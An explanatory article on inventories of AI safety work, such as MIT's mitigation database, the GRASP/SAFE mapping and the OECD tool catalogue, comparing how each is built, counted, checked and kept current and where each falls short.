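# Inventories of technical AI safety tools and organisations: what they cover, how they are built and where they fail

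## What an inventory of AI safety work is

An inventory of AI safety work is a structured list of methods, products, organisations or research projects intended to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some inventories are databases with hundreds of rows. Others are catalogues of software, maps with a symbol for each organisation, or long annual articles that sort the year's research papers by topic. Every inventory needs a rule for what to include and a scheme for sorting it, though the rule may be only the compiler's judgement.

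People want such lists because the field's growth has left advice on making AI safer scattered across government guidance, draft standards, academic papers and blog posts. The writers often use one term for several things. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, give the example of "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The term covers many methods and kinds of threat, and there is little agreement on who should do the testing. An official who demands red teaming and a company that reports having done it may therefore mean quite different activities.

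Saeri and colleagues, who work mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, built a database of safety measures for developers, regulators and auditors. They suggest that a regulator could use its categories to make a vague duty to "implement appropriate risk controls" measurable. Hodes and Corruble (2025), in *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*, address a broader audience. They led the SAFE mapping, a set of articles that link AI risks to safeguards, for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. They expect it to help officials decide what to fund, researchers find neglected problems, companies choose safeguards and investors find markets. The work has since grown into a project called GRASP at a school of government in Dubai, according to *AI safety solutions mapping* by the Organisation for Economic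 Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

Some inventories are meant for newcomers to the field. The research group Arb Research wrote the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* partly to help new researchers see their options, learn the existing criticisms of each and find someone to ask. The website AISafety.com has a map of organisations, programmes and projects. A single list is unlikely to work well for both a student who wants a name to write to and a compliance officer who wants an action that a company can carry out and document.

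### Terms

An *entry* is whatever an inventory's compilers count as one item, such as a measure, a piece of software or an organisation. The *inclusion criterion* is their rule for what gets an entry, and the *taxonomy* is the set of categories they sort entries into.

Saeri and colleagues, following the Society for Risk Analysis, define a *mitigation* as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. A *tool* is a usable product, such as software, a test set or a written procedure, that helps someone carry out a mitigation. For example, a program that filters dangerous content from a model's answers is a tool, and the filtering is the mitigation. A *research agenda* is a line of work that shares methods, aims or people across several papers and organisations. Agendas can be very loose. Arb Research puts the huge, leaderless effort to improve models by training them on feedback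 in the same class as Anthropic's tightly organised work on the inner circuits of neural networks.

*Coverage* is the share of tools or organisations fitting the inventory's own definition that have an entry. Compilers rarely know how many exist, so they usually have to guess the coverage. A *gap* is a risk or problem for which an inventory shows little or no work. It may reflect real neglect, or the compilers may have looked in the wrong places. *Self-submission* means letting a tool's makers or an organisation's members write their own entry. A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE.

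### Five questions for reading an inventory

Any of these lists becomes easier to judge once the reader has answers to five questions:

1. What counts as AI safety?
2. What counts as one entry?
3. Where do the entries come from?
4. Who sorts and checks them?
5. Who keeps them current?

Inventories differ so much in scope that two of them may hardly overlap. Saeri and colleagues accept measures against any unfortunate occurrence that may come from developing, deploying or using AI, so they include carbon accounting and whistleblower protection. Arb Research covers only technical work meant to stop future systems from having large unintended negative effects, which excludes work on misuse, policy, standards and legislation. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* collects tools for building systems that respect the OECD's AI principles, such as fairness and privacy. The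 criteria in *AI Safety World*, written for the original version of the AISafety.com map, require an organisation to have the reduction of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) as a goal. A firm that sells software for detecting bias in hiring systems could therefore enter the OECD catalogue but would not qualify for the map unless it also aimed to reduce existential risk.

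The size of an entry varies just as much. A row in the MIT database is a single recommendation, sometimes only a phrase. An article in the SAFE mapping describes a whole approach, including its limitations, sub-solutions, techniques and policies. The OECD's notion of a tool is much broader than the definition above, ranging from program code to employee workshops.

An inventory's sources shape its categories as well as its contents. Saeri and colleagues drew on 13 documents, most of them from institutions or authors in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) objects that a taxonomy built from published frameworks is theoretical, and adds categories to it for measures that people took in response to real incidents. The objection is partly fair, because a list of what frameworks recommend omits any measure that no framework mentions.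 But incident records cannot include responses to disasters that have not yet happened.

The OECD takes submissions from toolmakers and third parties, and also collects popular software projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. Self-submission will tend to favour people with something to promote, and a popularity threshold will tend to miss new or specialised work. AI Watch, a website that tracks people, organisations and products in AI safety, is more informal. Its developer, Issa Rice, says it has no firm inclusion criteria. Rice filled the product list from memory.

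Inventories differ in how they check their entries. Saeri and colleagues tried using large language models to extract mitigations from documents, but the models sometimes invented, merged or skipped items, so the team extracted the mitigations by hand. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says its reviewers are not specialists in most of the topics. The OECD states that its secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but also states in a disclaimer on the same page that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed". Most likely, staff check the description of each tool but not the tool itself. Inventories commonly list entries without evaluating them. Saeri and colleagues did not assess how well their 831 mitigations work, and Hodes and Corruble describe the SAFE mapping as mainly a catalogue of what is available. Being listed in an inventory is therefore weak evidence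 that a safeguard works.

Inventory upkeep tends to lapse. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* says that lists of courses, funders and local groups generally go stale, and that AISafety.com long made corrections ad hoc before adding scheduled sweeps through each database. The OECD removes an initiative if nobody updates it for two years. Hodes and Corruble say the schedule for the SAFE mapping depends on future funding. A bounty from the organisation Nonlinear funded the first version of the AISafety.com map, but Hamish, who launched it on the Effective Altruism Forum, knew of no plans for further funding.

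An inventory described as "living" may not change often. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes its mitigation database as living and regularly updated, but the July 2025 draft, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, and the December 2025 paper both report 831 mitigations from the same number of documents.

### One technique in four inventories

In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, the developers write principles in ordinary language. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using those principles, and the developers train it on the results. People compiling an inventory have to decide how many entries this method should have.

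Constitutional AI could take up several entries in the MIT database. Saeri and colleagues give constitutional AI training as an example under "Model Alignment", one of their 23 subcategories. Its written principles would go under "System Documentation", in another of the four main categories, because that subcategory covers "model specifications", documents that set out how a model should behave. The technique may also recur within a subcategory. The numbers of mitigations that Saeri and colleagues report for their 13 documents add up to exactly 831, the database's total, so they apparently did not merge duplicates. If so, a technique that three documents recommend would get three rows.

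Arb Research puts the same technique under one agenda, "Model specs and constitutions", along with deliberative alignment, a related method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers. The agenda lists 11 outputs. Some of this work may also appear elsewhere in the review, because Arb Research lets people and papers appear under more than one agenda.

A tool catalogue has no natural place for the technique itself. If a company packaged the training code and submitted it to the OECD, the code would count as one technical tool. A course that taught staff to draft good principles could be listed separately as an educational tool. If nobody packaged or submitted anything, the technique could be missing from the catalogue even if large companies used it every day.

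A map of organisations doesn't show techniques such as constitutional AI. Anthropic has a symbol, but the researchers who work on the method generally don't have their own, because the *AI Safety World* criteria group individuals with their organisation or research agenda. The map would look the same if Anthropic abandoned constitutional AI.

### Why the totals do not compare

The headline numbers of three inventories show the problem at a larger scale.

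| Inventory | Total | What one unit is | What distorts the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 831 | A recommendation in one of 13 documents | The same measure may recur in several documents |
| Hodes and Corruble | About 80 | An article about a risk or about a safeguard | Problems and answers count alike |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | About 700 | A link to a paper, post or organisation | The reviewers kept about a third of the links they had collected |

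The counts for the MIT database (831) and the SAFE mapping (80) are not a good measure of their relative thoroughness. One SAFE article can describe an approach that would fill many rows in the MIT database, and some of the 80 articles describe no safeguard. The Shallow Review is also inconsistent about its own size, giving 800 links in its introduction and about 700 in its methods section.

Another reason not to add the totals together is that inventories reuse each other's entries. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is itself a catalogue, and it supplied 83 of the 831 MIT entries. Another 42 come from the Unified Control Framework, whose first author, Ian Eisenberg, is head of AI at the governance company Credo AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that Credo AI then built its Harmonized Controls Framework partly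 on the MIT taxonomy. A future compiler who treated Credo's framework as an independent source could collect some of the same measures twice.

Percentages can mislead in the same way as raw totals. "Model Alignment" holds nine of the 831 MIT entries, about 1%. That subcategory includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers more like the better-rated ones. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on the broader effort to improve models by optimising their outputs, most of them at the large AI companies. The MIT database is drawn from policy documents, which mostly discuss testing, risk management and data governance, so the 1% measures how often the writers of those documents mention alignment techniques rather than how many people work on them. Saeri and colleagues also warn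 that how often a mitigation appears need not reflect its importance or how widely companies have adopted it.

### A short chronology

Rice began developing AI Watch on 23 October 2017. Everitt, Lea and Hutter published their *AGI Safety Literature Review* in 2018. The MIT AI Risk Repository (2024) describes research on the safety of artificial general intelligence as still an emerging field at that time. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced the second version of the AISafety.com map, dates the first version to 2023. Arb Research's third annual review covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025.

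Universities and international bodies became more prominent from 2024. MIT's repository of AI risks appeared that year, and the Global Partnership on AI included the SAFE project in its 2024 work plan. Gipiškis and colleagues released their catalogue in October 2024. Hodes and Corruble's report on the SAFE mapping is dated March 2025. The MIT group posted its draft mitigation database on 28 July 2025, and the full paper came out that December. An extension of that taxonomy to real incidents followed in March 2026.

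## Databases that match AI risks to mitigations

People responsible for an AI system often start from a particular risk, such as a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen, and want to know what would reduce it. To answer them, a database needs a list of risks, a list of mitigations and links between the two. The MIT group has both lists, but in April 2026 it was still exploring how to link them. GRASP, the Dubai project that grew out of the SAFE mapping, has links, which people wrote by hand for far fewer items.

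### How the MIT team built its list

Saeri and colleagues call their method a rapid evidence scan. It is quicker and less strict than a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by rules that others could repeat. They started with documents they already knew, followed up the references and looked for other work by prominent authors and organisations, partly by watching social media, then screened the results informally. A document qualified if it was public, dated from 2023 to 2025 and set out a framework or other structured list of mitigations.

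Thirteen documents passed the screening. They include the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a guide to safety practices from the UK's science department, the International AI Safety Report of 2025, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a California Senate bill. *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database* (Lloyd George, 2025) provides a slide deck with excerpts from all 13, so outsiders can inspect what was included. They can't repeat the selection, because the team screened by informal judgement. The team also wanted documents that were already widely discussed, so a good safeguard known only to specialists had little chance of being included.

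The team went through each document and took every item that fitted their definition of a mitigation. They recorded an identifier, a name and a description, in the document's own words where possible. They also had to decide where one mitigation ended and the next began, which matters a great deal later. For example, an instruction for companies to test a model before release and let outside experts help could become one row or two.

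The team began the taxonomy with four of the documents. They tried sorting the mitigations by stage of risk management, by stage in the life of an AI system, by who acts, by the risk addressed, and by whether the target is a technical system or human behaviour. Sorting by risk would have produced a database that matches risks to mitigations. They chose a scheme that combined the stage in the system's life with the type of target, because it covered the largest share of items. They then classified everything they had extracted, collected what did not fit, revised the categories and tested the new version on another document. After three rounds they had four categories, divided into 23 subcategories.

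| Category | What it covers | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Process | Testing, data handling, release, monitoring, response to incidents | 295 | 36% |
| Governance & Oversight | Who makes decisions about safety, and under what rules | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency & Accountability | Disclosure, outside access, users' rights | 171 | 21% |
| Technical & Security | Safeguards in the model and the computers that run it | 101 | 12% |
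| Not classified | | 16 | 2% |

Saeri and colleagues admit in the July 2025 draft that they sacrificed coherence for breadth. Coherence suffers most in the two largest subcategories, Testing & Auditing (127 rows) and Risk Management (125), which together hold 30% of the database. Risk Management includes both assessing whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate and updating the checks a company makes before it buys a generative AI product. One of the database's 13 sources is a 2023 survey of experts on 50 safety practices, in which "enterprise risk management" drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26%.

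The draft warns that an organisation could do almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk and claim to be doing risk management. This is a problem for the regulator the team hopes to help, because matching a vague duty to an equally vague category doesn't make the duty more measurable. The team is considering splitting both subcategories, for instance by separating risk assessment from risk treatment, or internal testing from external testing.

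### What the row counts measure

The 12% for technical and security measures would be higher under a more ordinary definition of "technical". Saeri and colleagues put red teaming, penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system to find its flaws) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities under Operational Process, because they treat this work as part of running a system rather than as safeguards inside it. Moving all of Testing & Auditing, the subcategory that contains this work, into the technical category would raise that category's share to 27%. But the subcategory also includes compliance audits, so on most people's definition the share is probably between 12% and 27%.

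Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is harder to classify. The December paper's introduction lists it among the approaches specific to AI, but none of the team's examples for its 23 subcategories include it.

The uneven number of rows from each source causes a larger distortion. NIST's profile supplied 203 rows and the UK guide 170, together 373 of the 831, or 45%. The other 11 sources average about 42 rows each. The International AI Safety Report supplied 26, about an eighth of NIST's number, probably because NIST's profile divides its advice into smaller items. If NIST had grouped the same advice into 50 items, the database would have 153 fewer rows and all the percentages would shift.

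Saeri and colleagues also report how many of the 13 documents mention each subcategory, which gives every document equal weight. The two measures can give very different results.

| Subcategory | Rows | Documents out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Management | 125 | 13 |
| Testing & Auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Safety Decision Frameworks | 31 | 11 |
| Model & Infrastructure Security | 32 | 11 |
| Data Governance | 57 | 7 |
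| Whistleblower Reporting & Protection | 10 | 7 |
| Environmental Impact Management | 11 | 5 |
| Model Alignment | 9 | 5 |
| Staged Deployment | 8 | 5 |
| Conflict of Interest Protections | 8 | 3 |

Data governance has nearly six times as many rows as whistleblower protection, but the two appear in the same number of documents. Safety decision frameworks, which are rules such as "pause deployment if the model can do X", have far fewer rows than data governance but appear in four more documents. Whistleblower protection and decision frameworks may have fewer rows because they take fewer sentences to recommend.

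Counting documents is also flawed, because it gives a passing mention as much weight as a chapter. The document count is still the better column to use for most purposes, because no single long document can dominate it.

Model alignment comes out low on both measures. The July draft singles it out as rarely mentioned in the sources despite its "fundamental importance" in addressing catastrophic risks. The December paper says each of the five rarest subcategories makes up less than 1% of the total, but by its own counts only Staged Deployment and Conflict of Interest Protections do, and Model Alignment is just above 1%. Saeri and colleagues leave open whether such mitigations are neglected or just seldom mentioned.

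The team classified 98% of the items. This gives the taxonomy only limited support, because a high rate is not hard to reach with subcategories as broad as Risk Management. The 16 items the team could not classify are more informative. Several concern the character of an organisation, such as a safety-first culture, and the team suggests that these do not break down into discrete actions. Others, such as the advice to apply controls throughout a system's life, are too general to fit a single category.

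One of the leftover mitigations, proposed by Gipiškis and colleagues, is to design models so that altering them for malicious purposes costs too much. It looks like an ordinary technical safeguard and seems to belong under Model Safety Engineering, whose definition covers protection against exploitation. Other readers might well have sorted some of the 831 mitigations differently.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They did not search systematically or consult experts extensively, and they excluded non-English documents and industry-specific measures. Besides effectiveness, the taxonomy leaves out what a mitigation costs and how it interacts with others.

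Leaving out cost and how measures interact may matter as much as leaving out effectiveness. A small company that can afford three measures needs to know which three work well together, and a database that treats 831 items as separate and equal doesn't show this. The database also offers little to anyone except the builders of the most capable systems. The July draft gives the example of a shopper who has to deal with an AI assistant to return a faulty item, and raises the question of what people in that position can do to reduce the risk.

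### Can language models do the extracting?

Saeri and colleagues originally planned to rely heavily on language models to extract mitigations from 13 documents. They gave documents to Anthropic's Claude 4 models and OpenAI's o3 with a structured prompt asking for all the mitigations. Partway through, they noticed that the models were omitting, merging and inventing mitigations.

Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. A reviewer can catch an invented item by looking for it in the source, but finding a missing one means rereading the whole document, which is most of the work the model was meant to save. Merged items lower the row counts without leaving an obvious gap.

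The two versions of the study describe the repair slightly differently, though in both, people read every document. In the draft, team members audited the database against the documents. In the December paper, Saeri and colleagues compared each model's list with one that an author had extracted by hand.

The team found the models more useful for suggesting a category for each item, but the reason given is that a person reviewed every suggestion, which supports the procedure more than the models. Neither version gives an error rate for extraction, so readers can't tell whether the models missed one item in a hundred or one in five, and there is no baseline for testing newer models. The finding about extraction is a good reason to check machine-extracted items, but it is weak evidence of how well current systems would extract them.

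MIT researchers have since used language models again, to sort more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover. They worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes the project. CSET says that for the pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents.

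It is right to compare models with people before using them at scale, and doing so improves on the experience with the mitigation database. But six documents are too few to justify much confidence in the sorting of a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative itself calls the resulting patterns "indicative" and in need of further analysis. The comparison also covered only classification, so it did not test whether a model can find every recommendation in a long report.

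### An outside test against news reports

*When AI Fails, What Works?* makes the most ambitious use of automatic extraction, testing the MIT taxonomy on responses to real incidents. Researchers in Skopje and Boston collected 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used GPT-5-mini to extract what each article said people had done about the problem. About 6,900 articles mentioned a response. The model then drafted new categories from these responses in batches. The researchers compared the new categories with MIT's by hand and grouped those that did not match.

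They ended up with nine new subcategories, seven of them in four new main categories:

- **Corrective and restrictive actions**, such as withdrawing a feature or pausing its use in one region
- **Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions**, such as lawsuits, court orders and fines
- **Financial, economic and market controls**, such as compensation or a ban on procurement
- **Avoidance and denial**, in which a company rejects responsibility or denies that any harm took place

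The model then assigned up to five subcategories to each article's mitigations, producing 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 fell into the new subcategories. The researchers describe this as a 67% increase in coverage, which is the number of labels in the new subcategories divided by the number in MIT's original ones. The new subcategories' share of all labels, 40%, is a more natural measure of how much of the material the original subcategories did not cover.

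Even 40% probably overstates how much MIT missed. Taking a faulty system offline counts as new here, although MIT's Incident Response & Recovery already includes emergency shutdown and rollback. Limits on who may use a system, and for what, also overlap with MIT's Access Management.

A list of safeguards should not include the denial category, because the researchers say that denial serves to limit a company's liability rather than to reduce the harm. It is still useful to know how often companies respond this way.

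The extraction has similar trouble with companies' statements about themselves. GPT-5-mini extracted nine mitigations from one article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. Some are real measures, such as removing more than 50 channels, but one is an apology and another is YouTube's statement that it acts quickly whenever it discovers inappropriate content. YouTube could make that claim about its habits without taking any action.

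The researchers reviewed 300 randomly chosen classified texts by hand and judged accuracy by whether they agreed with one another about the labels, but they publish no accuracy figure. They report that different prompts changed each category's share by only 1 to 3%, which shows that the model was consistent, but it could have been making the same mistake every time. The manual review concerned the labels, so it provides little evidence about mitigations that the model failed to extract.

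Some of the additions are justified despite these doubts. One new subcategory covers training and support for staff, users and victims. The 16 items that the MIT team could not place include a programme to teach employees about AI and its risks, so two teams working from quite different material found the same gap. The MIT team may also have missed the role of courts and regulators, because its sources mostly cover what developers should do, and a developer's own safety plan is unlikely to cover lawsuits against it.

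### The missing links between mitigations and risks

A developer worried about the pathogen case would find plenty of relevant material in the MIT database, but it would be spread across the taxonomy. Methods for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge are under Model Safety Engineering, tests for dangerous capabilities under Testing & Auditing, identity checks on customers under Access Management, and methods for removing harmful content from training data under Data Governance. The developer has to know about these approaches already to look for them.

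Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks a critical next step. They say many of the items they collected do not specify a risk, but their description of the sources makes this problem look smaller.

| Does the document link its mitigations to risks? | Documents | Rows | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, explicitly | 7 | 539 | 65% |
| Only by mentioning risks in its descriptions | 2 | 221 | 27% |
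| No | 4 | 71 | 9% |

Nearly two thirds of the rows come from documents that explicitly map risks to mitigations. The Unified Control Framework, for example, links a control for validating alignment to the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals against human ones. Some of the seven documents may map only part of their contents. But the team's extraction form had no field for the risk, so the team did not systematically record these links. Recovering them would be an easier start than building a mapping from scratch, although someone would still have to translate seven different lists of risks into one.

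MIT's additions since then have mostly made the existing data easier to reach. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website that brings together the initiative's separate datasets. Michaels built it during a fellowship after finding the originals awkward to use. Visitors choose from a taxonomy of seven risk domains and 24 subdomains, then see risks from the academic literature, reported incidents and governance documents side by side. Michaels and colleagues call this "co-location rather than synthesis" and leave readers to draw the connections.

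That description is honest, and its restraint is sensible given the data. Each incident is listed under only one risk domain, even when it involves several, and most of the governance documents are American. Comparing the number of documents with the number of incidents in a subdomain could therefore show a "gap" that results from how the data were collected and classified.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* says the mitigation taxonomy is meant to let people compare responses and match them to specific risks. The matching was not yet available in April 2026. Michaels was exploring a systematic mapping between the risk and mitigation taxonomies for a later release.

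The amount of work depends on how specific the links are. Matching 24 risk subdomains with 23 mitigation subcategories means judging 552 pairs, which a small team could do in a few weeks. But the result might not be very useful. Testing & Auditing has some bearing on nearly every risk, so the developer worried about pathogens would learn only that testing helps. Matching individual items would be far more informative, but 1,600 risks and 831 mitigations make about 1.3 million possible pairs. Any practical version will have to rely on existing links, language models or a shortlist of the most important risks.

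After the Navigator's launch, the MIT AI Risk Initiative also wrote a guide for AI assistants on using its resources. The guide still calls the mitigation taxonomy preliminary and warns that the site is a research prototype. It says that the Navigator connects mitigations with the other datasets through a shared structure, which could mean anything from links between individual items to panels displayed side by side. It tells assistants to keep mitigations separate from evidence about whether they work.

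The larger revision has been slow to appear. In August 2025 Lloyd George wrote that the team was conducting a systematic review of mitigation frameworks, which would address the weakest part of the original method. The later guide does not list such a review among its reports.

Other groups linked risks to mitigations from the start. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues pairs sources of risk with measures against them. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system from IBM Research that goes further by starting from a company's description of how it intends to use AI. The system estimates which risks apply and returns mitigations linked to them. It draws on several risk frameworks, which the developers joined through a common ontology (a formal scheme of concepts and the relations between them).

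This suits a business that knows what it wants to build but has no list of risks. It also adds a step that can go wrong. If the system overlooks a risk, the user will not see the mitigations for it, and may not notice the omission because the list of controls looks complete.

### GRASP's hand-written links

GRASP uses a slower method: people write an article about each risk or safeguard and connect the articles. Hodes and Corruble list three funders: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; the Global Partnership on AI's support centre in Tokyo; and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. The French AI safety centre CeSIA led the research, with contributions from Apart Research and a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

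Despite the international backing, the SAFE report carries a notice that it did not go to the members of the Global Partnership or the OECD for approval and does not represent their positions. The Global Partnership merged with the OECD while the project was under way.

The team reviewed academic papers, industry reports and existing databases, then arranged the risks and solutions in a hierarchy. They wrote the articles to standard templates, with several stages of review, and then tagged each one. Because they could not cover everything, they gave priority to general-purpose AI and to topics on which they thought policymakers needed clarity. Hodes and Corruble say that experts in technical and policy fields validated the articles, but not how many experts read each one or what happened when reviewers disagreed, so the expert review could have been a close reading or a quick look.

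There are three templates:

- A **risk article** defines the risk, places it among broader ones, explains what drives it, and links to related risks and to any available solutions.
- A **solution article** explains how a safeguard works and which risks it addresses. It lists tools, techniques, policies and narrower versions of the same idea, and it has a section on limitations.
- An **early solution article** does the same for an approach still under development, with notes on the state of the research and what it needs next.

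The limitations section is an advantage over MIT's rows, which have only a name and a description. Someone looking up a filter for dangerous requests should learn about its weaknesses on the same page. The separate template for early work also helps companies avoid planning around something that exists only in research papers.

Tags record the type of harm, the timing (before or after deployment, for instance) and the type of AI. The AI-type tags distinguish narrow from general systems, tools from autonomous agents, and systems below human ability from those above it. A bank buying a credit-scoring model could in principle use them to filter out articles about superhuman agents. The tags evidently needed more work, since Hodes and Corruble planned a better tag system "with proper documentation".

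The SAFE report and the OECD's article on the project group risks differently. The report uses three broad groups: malicious use, harmful side effects on society, and misalignment or loss of control. The article lists eight areas, and according to it, the team built on MIT's repository of risks. The eight areas resemble MIT's seven domains, but loss of control and the race to build advanced AI have their own headings, while human-computer interaction has none.

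The developer worried about pathogens should be able to find safeguards in fewer steps through GRASP than through the MIT database, because GRASP links malicious use to AI-assisted bioterrorism and then to articles about safeguards. The links also show which risks lack safeguards, and Hodes and Corruble suggest that an area with few or no solutions deserves attention from policymakers and funders. However, GRASP has about 80 articles, chosen under tight resources, so a risk may have no solution attached because nobody has written the article yet.

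### GRASP's claims and its contents

In the SAFE report's summary, Hodes and Corruble list a database of organisations and researchers who are developing safety measures among the mapping's features. One stated objective is to let users "instantly identify and connect" with them. Later in the report, however, they list adding information about organisations and researchers as future work, so the project had not yet built the directory that the summary describes.

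The report contradicts itself about whether its mapping assesses how well solutions work. One answer in its FAQ says that it does wherever there is evidence. Another, a page later, says that the mapping mainly catalogues solutions and points to outside studies where these exist. The second answer is probably more accurate, because the templates have a section for limitations but none for results.

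The claim that GRASP was first is also doubtful. Hodes and Corruble say that its mapping "uniquely connects" risks to solutions, unlike earlier databases. But Gipiškis and colleagues had published their catalogue some months before GRASP's launch, and NIST's 2024 profile also ties its actions to risks. GRASP is easier to browse than a long technical document, which is a worthwhile difference but smaller than the one Hodes and Corruble claim.

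Reports of the project's size differ. ITEdgeNews (2025), covering the launch in Paris on 9 February 2025, said that the project had analysed more than 80 types of risk and classified over 200 solutions. The SAFE report, dated a month later, gives a combined total of about 80 articles on risks and solutions. If each risk type had its own article, there would be none left for solutions.

The launch notice may have counted the tools, techniques and narrower variants inside the solution articles, which would explain the difference between the figures, but neither document says so. It is safer to think of GRASP as about 80 explanatory articles, some of which mention many safeguards, than as a database of 200 documented solutions.

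The report also shows signs of haste. It directs readers to the "dedicated online platform [insert website URL]", although ITEdgeNews had printed the address the month before. Experts can email corrections to articles, which leaves upkeep to whoever reads the inbox. A built-in way to submit changes is planned.

Before the launch, the OECD's article said that the team would update the mapping continuously and that experts from organisations including RAND and the Canadian institute Mila reviewed it regularly. Hodes and Corruble, however, said that updates would depend on funding. The date of the last revision matters more to a user of GRASP than the number of articles, because some safeguards, such as those for AI agents, have changed a great deal since early 2025.

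The OECD article also describes a listing in the OECD's catalogue of tools as "a key goal". A listing would bring more visitors and put some pressure on the project to stay current, because the catalogue has a two-year limit on stale entries.

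## Catalogues of tools, and studies that checked the tools

The OECD catalogue that GRASP's makers hoped to join helps people find out what tools are available, which is a simpler purpose than matching safeguards to risks. A company that wants software for testing a chatbot, or a ministry that wants a checklist for buying one, can browse entries from many countries and follow a link to each product.

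A catalogue entry can include three separate claims about a tool: that it exists, that it does what its description says, and that using it reduces risk. A tool can exist without working, and even a working tool may not reduce risk, for instance if it correctly detects bias at a company where nobody acts on the results. People who compile catalogues check little beyond whether a tool exists, although the descriptions they publish often say that it reduces risk.

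### How a tool gets into the OECD catalogue

Both toolmakers and third parties can use the OECD submission form, which allows up to 80 words for the tool's description. Submitters must state their relation to the tool and provide at least one link, which can lead to a website, a code repository or a Slack workspace (a group chat). The form also has sections on details such as the tool's type, origin and scope, but none for test results.

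Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, said the OECD cannot vet every tool, Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for an association of privacy professionals. Her statement supports the view that the secretariat's staff check the tools' descriptions rather than the tools themselves.

The OECD judges the popularity of the GitHub projects it collects by their stars, which users give to projects they like, and forks, which are copies programmers make to work on. Its explanation of the method gives the threshold as the top 1% of projects in one paragraph and the top 10% for each AI principle in another. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the tool's purpose and target users, and a review follows. Popularity is decent evidence that a tool exists and that people can install it, but poor evidence that its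 method is sound, as the history of the explanation tool SHAP shows (below).

Partner organisations supply entries too. Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the British hub would add standards from its database as they became available. The OECD catalogue was also due to include the UK government's case studies, so the two collections probably overlap.

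A full entry has 17 descriptive fields plus tags. The fields include the tool's type, objectives, maturity, usage rights, target sector and required skills, and the stage of an AI system's life cycle it applies to. None is clearly meant for evidence that the tool works. The "Validity" field may well cover where or for how long a tool applies, since it sits between "Target users" and "Enforcement". Visitors can filter by type, origin and scope on the front page.

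The front page shows no total, so the catalogue's current size is uncertain. The 20 newest entries in late November 2026 were uploaded between 12 October and 12 November, which suggests that the OECD was adding about 20 a month. Thirteen were technical tools and seven were procedural. Seven of the 20 related to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, so the catalogue is keeping up with what people are building.

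Those 20 entries show how broadly the OECD interprets "tool". CREST, a cybersecurity body, has one entry for its nine principles on using AI and another for a charter whose signatories support the same nine principles. The 20 also include NVIDIA's code for proving that a graphics chip is genuine and untampered with. The OECD doesn't publish a total, and one would mean little because the entries overlap and differ so much in kind.

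### What self-submission does to a description

The OECD catalogue's entry *Holistic AI risk mitigation roadmaps* describes a set of guides from Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software. According to the entry, the guides "will help your enterprise mitigate some of the most common AI risks" and cover "all key technical risk verticals". A neutral cataloguer might have written that each guide describes one technical risk and some possible solutions, with Python code that users can adapt.

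The entry also includes that plainer information, which is useful. But the 80-word description is written as if to a customer, with a promise of reduced risk and no evidence that the code works. It also leaves out any weaknesses, which a seller has little reason to mention.

The OECD lets users attach accounts of their own experience with a tool, which could supply what the vendor left out. But users have to volunteer these accounts, and another OECD entry, for a data documentation tool, had none.

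Most of the newest descriptions are much better. They are written in short factual sentences, and several include a caveat. The entry for a Korean record-keeping product says that the product is at an early stage and does not certify compliance, and a checklist based on work by the security group OWASP comes with a note that OWASP has not endorsed it. The uniform style suggests that someone now edits submissions or gives submitters a template.

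Neutral wording has a drawback too, because readers find an untested claim harder to discount when it doesn't read like a sales pitch. According to the entry for Bernstein, a program that runs several AI agents at once, signed receipts let users verify its runs offline. That may be true, but the entry gives no sign that anyone outside the project has tried it.

Vendors also use their listings as advertising. Holistic AI announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and called them "the approved tools". One was a bias audit that the company described as "fully independent and impartial". A press release from Holistic AI (2024) then described the catalogue as a source of "robust solutions". A customer who saw these announcements but not the OECD's disclaimer could easily think that an intergovernmental body had tested and passed the products.

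### The UK's case studies

The UK government's portfolio covers AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets criteria such as laws, standards or an organisation's own values. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, launched the portfolio in June 2023 with the trade association techUK. The centre later became a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

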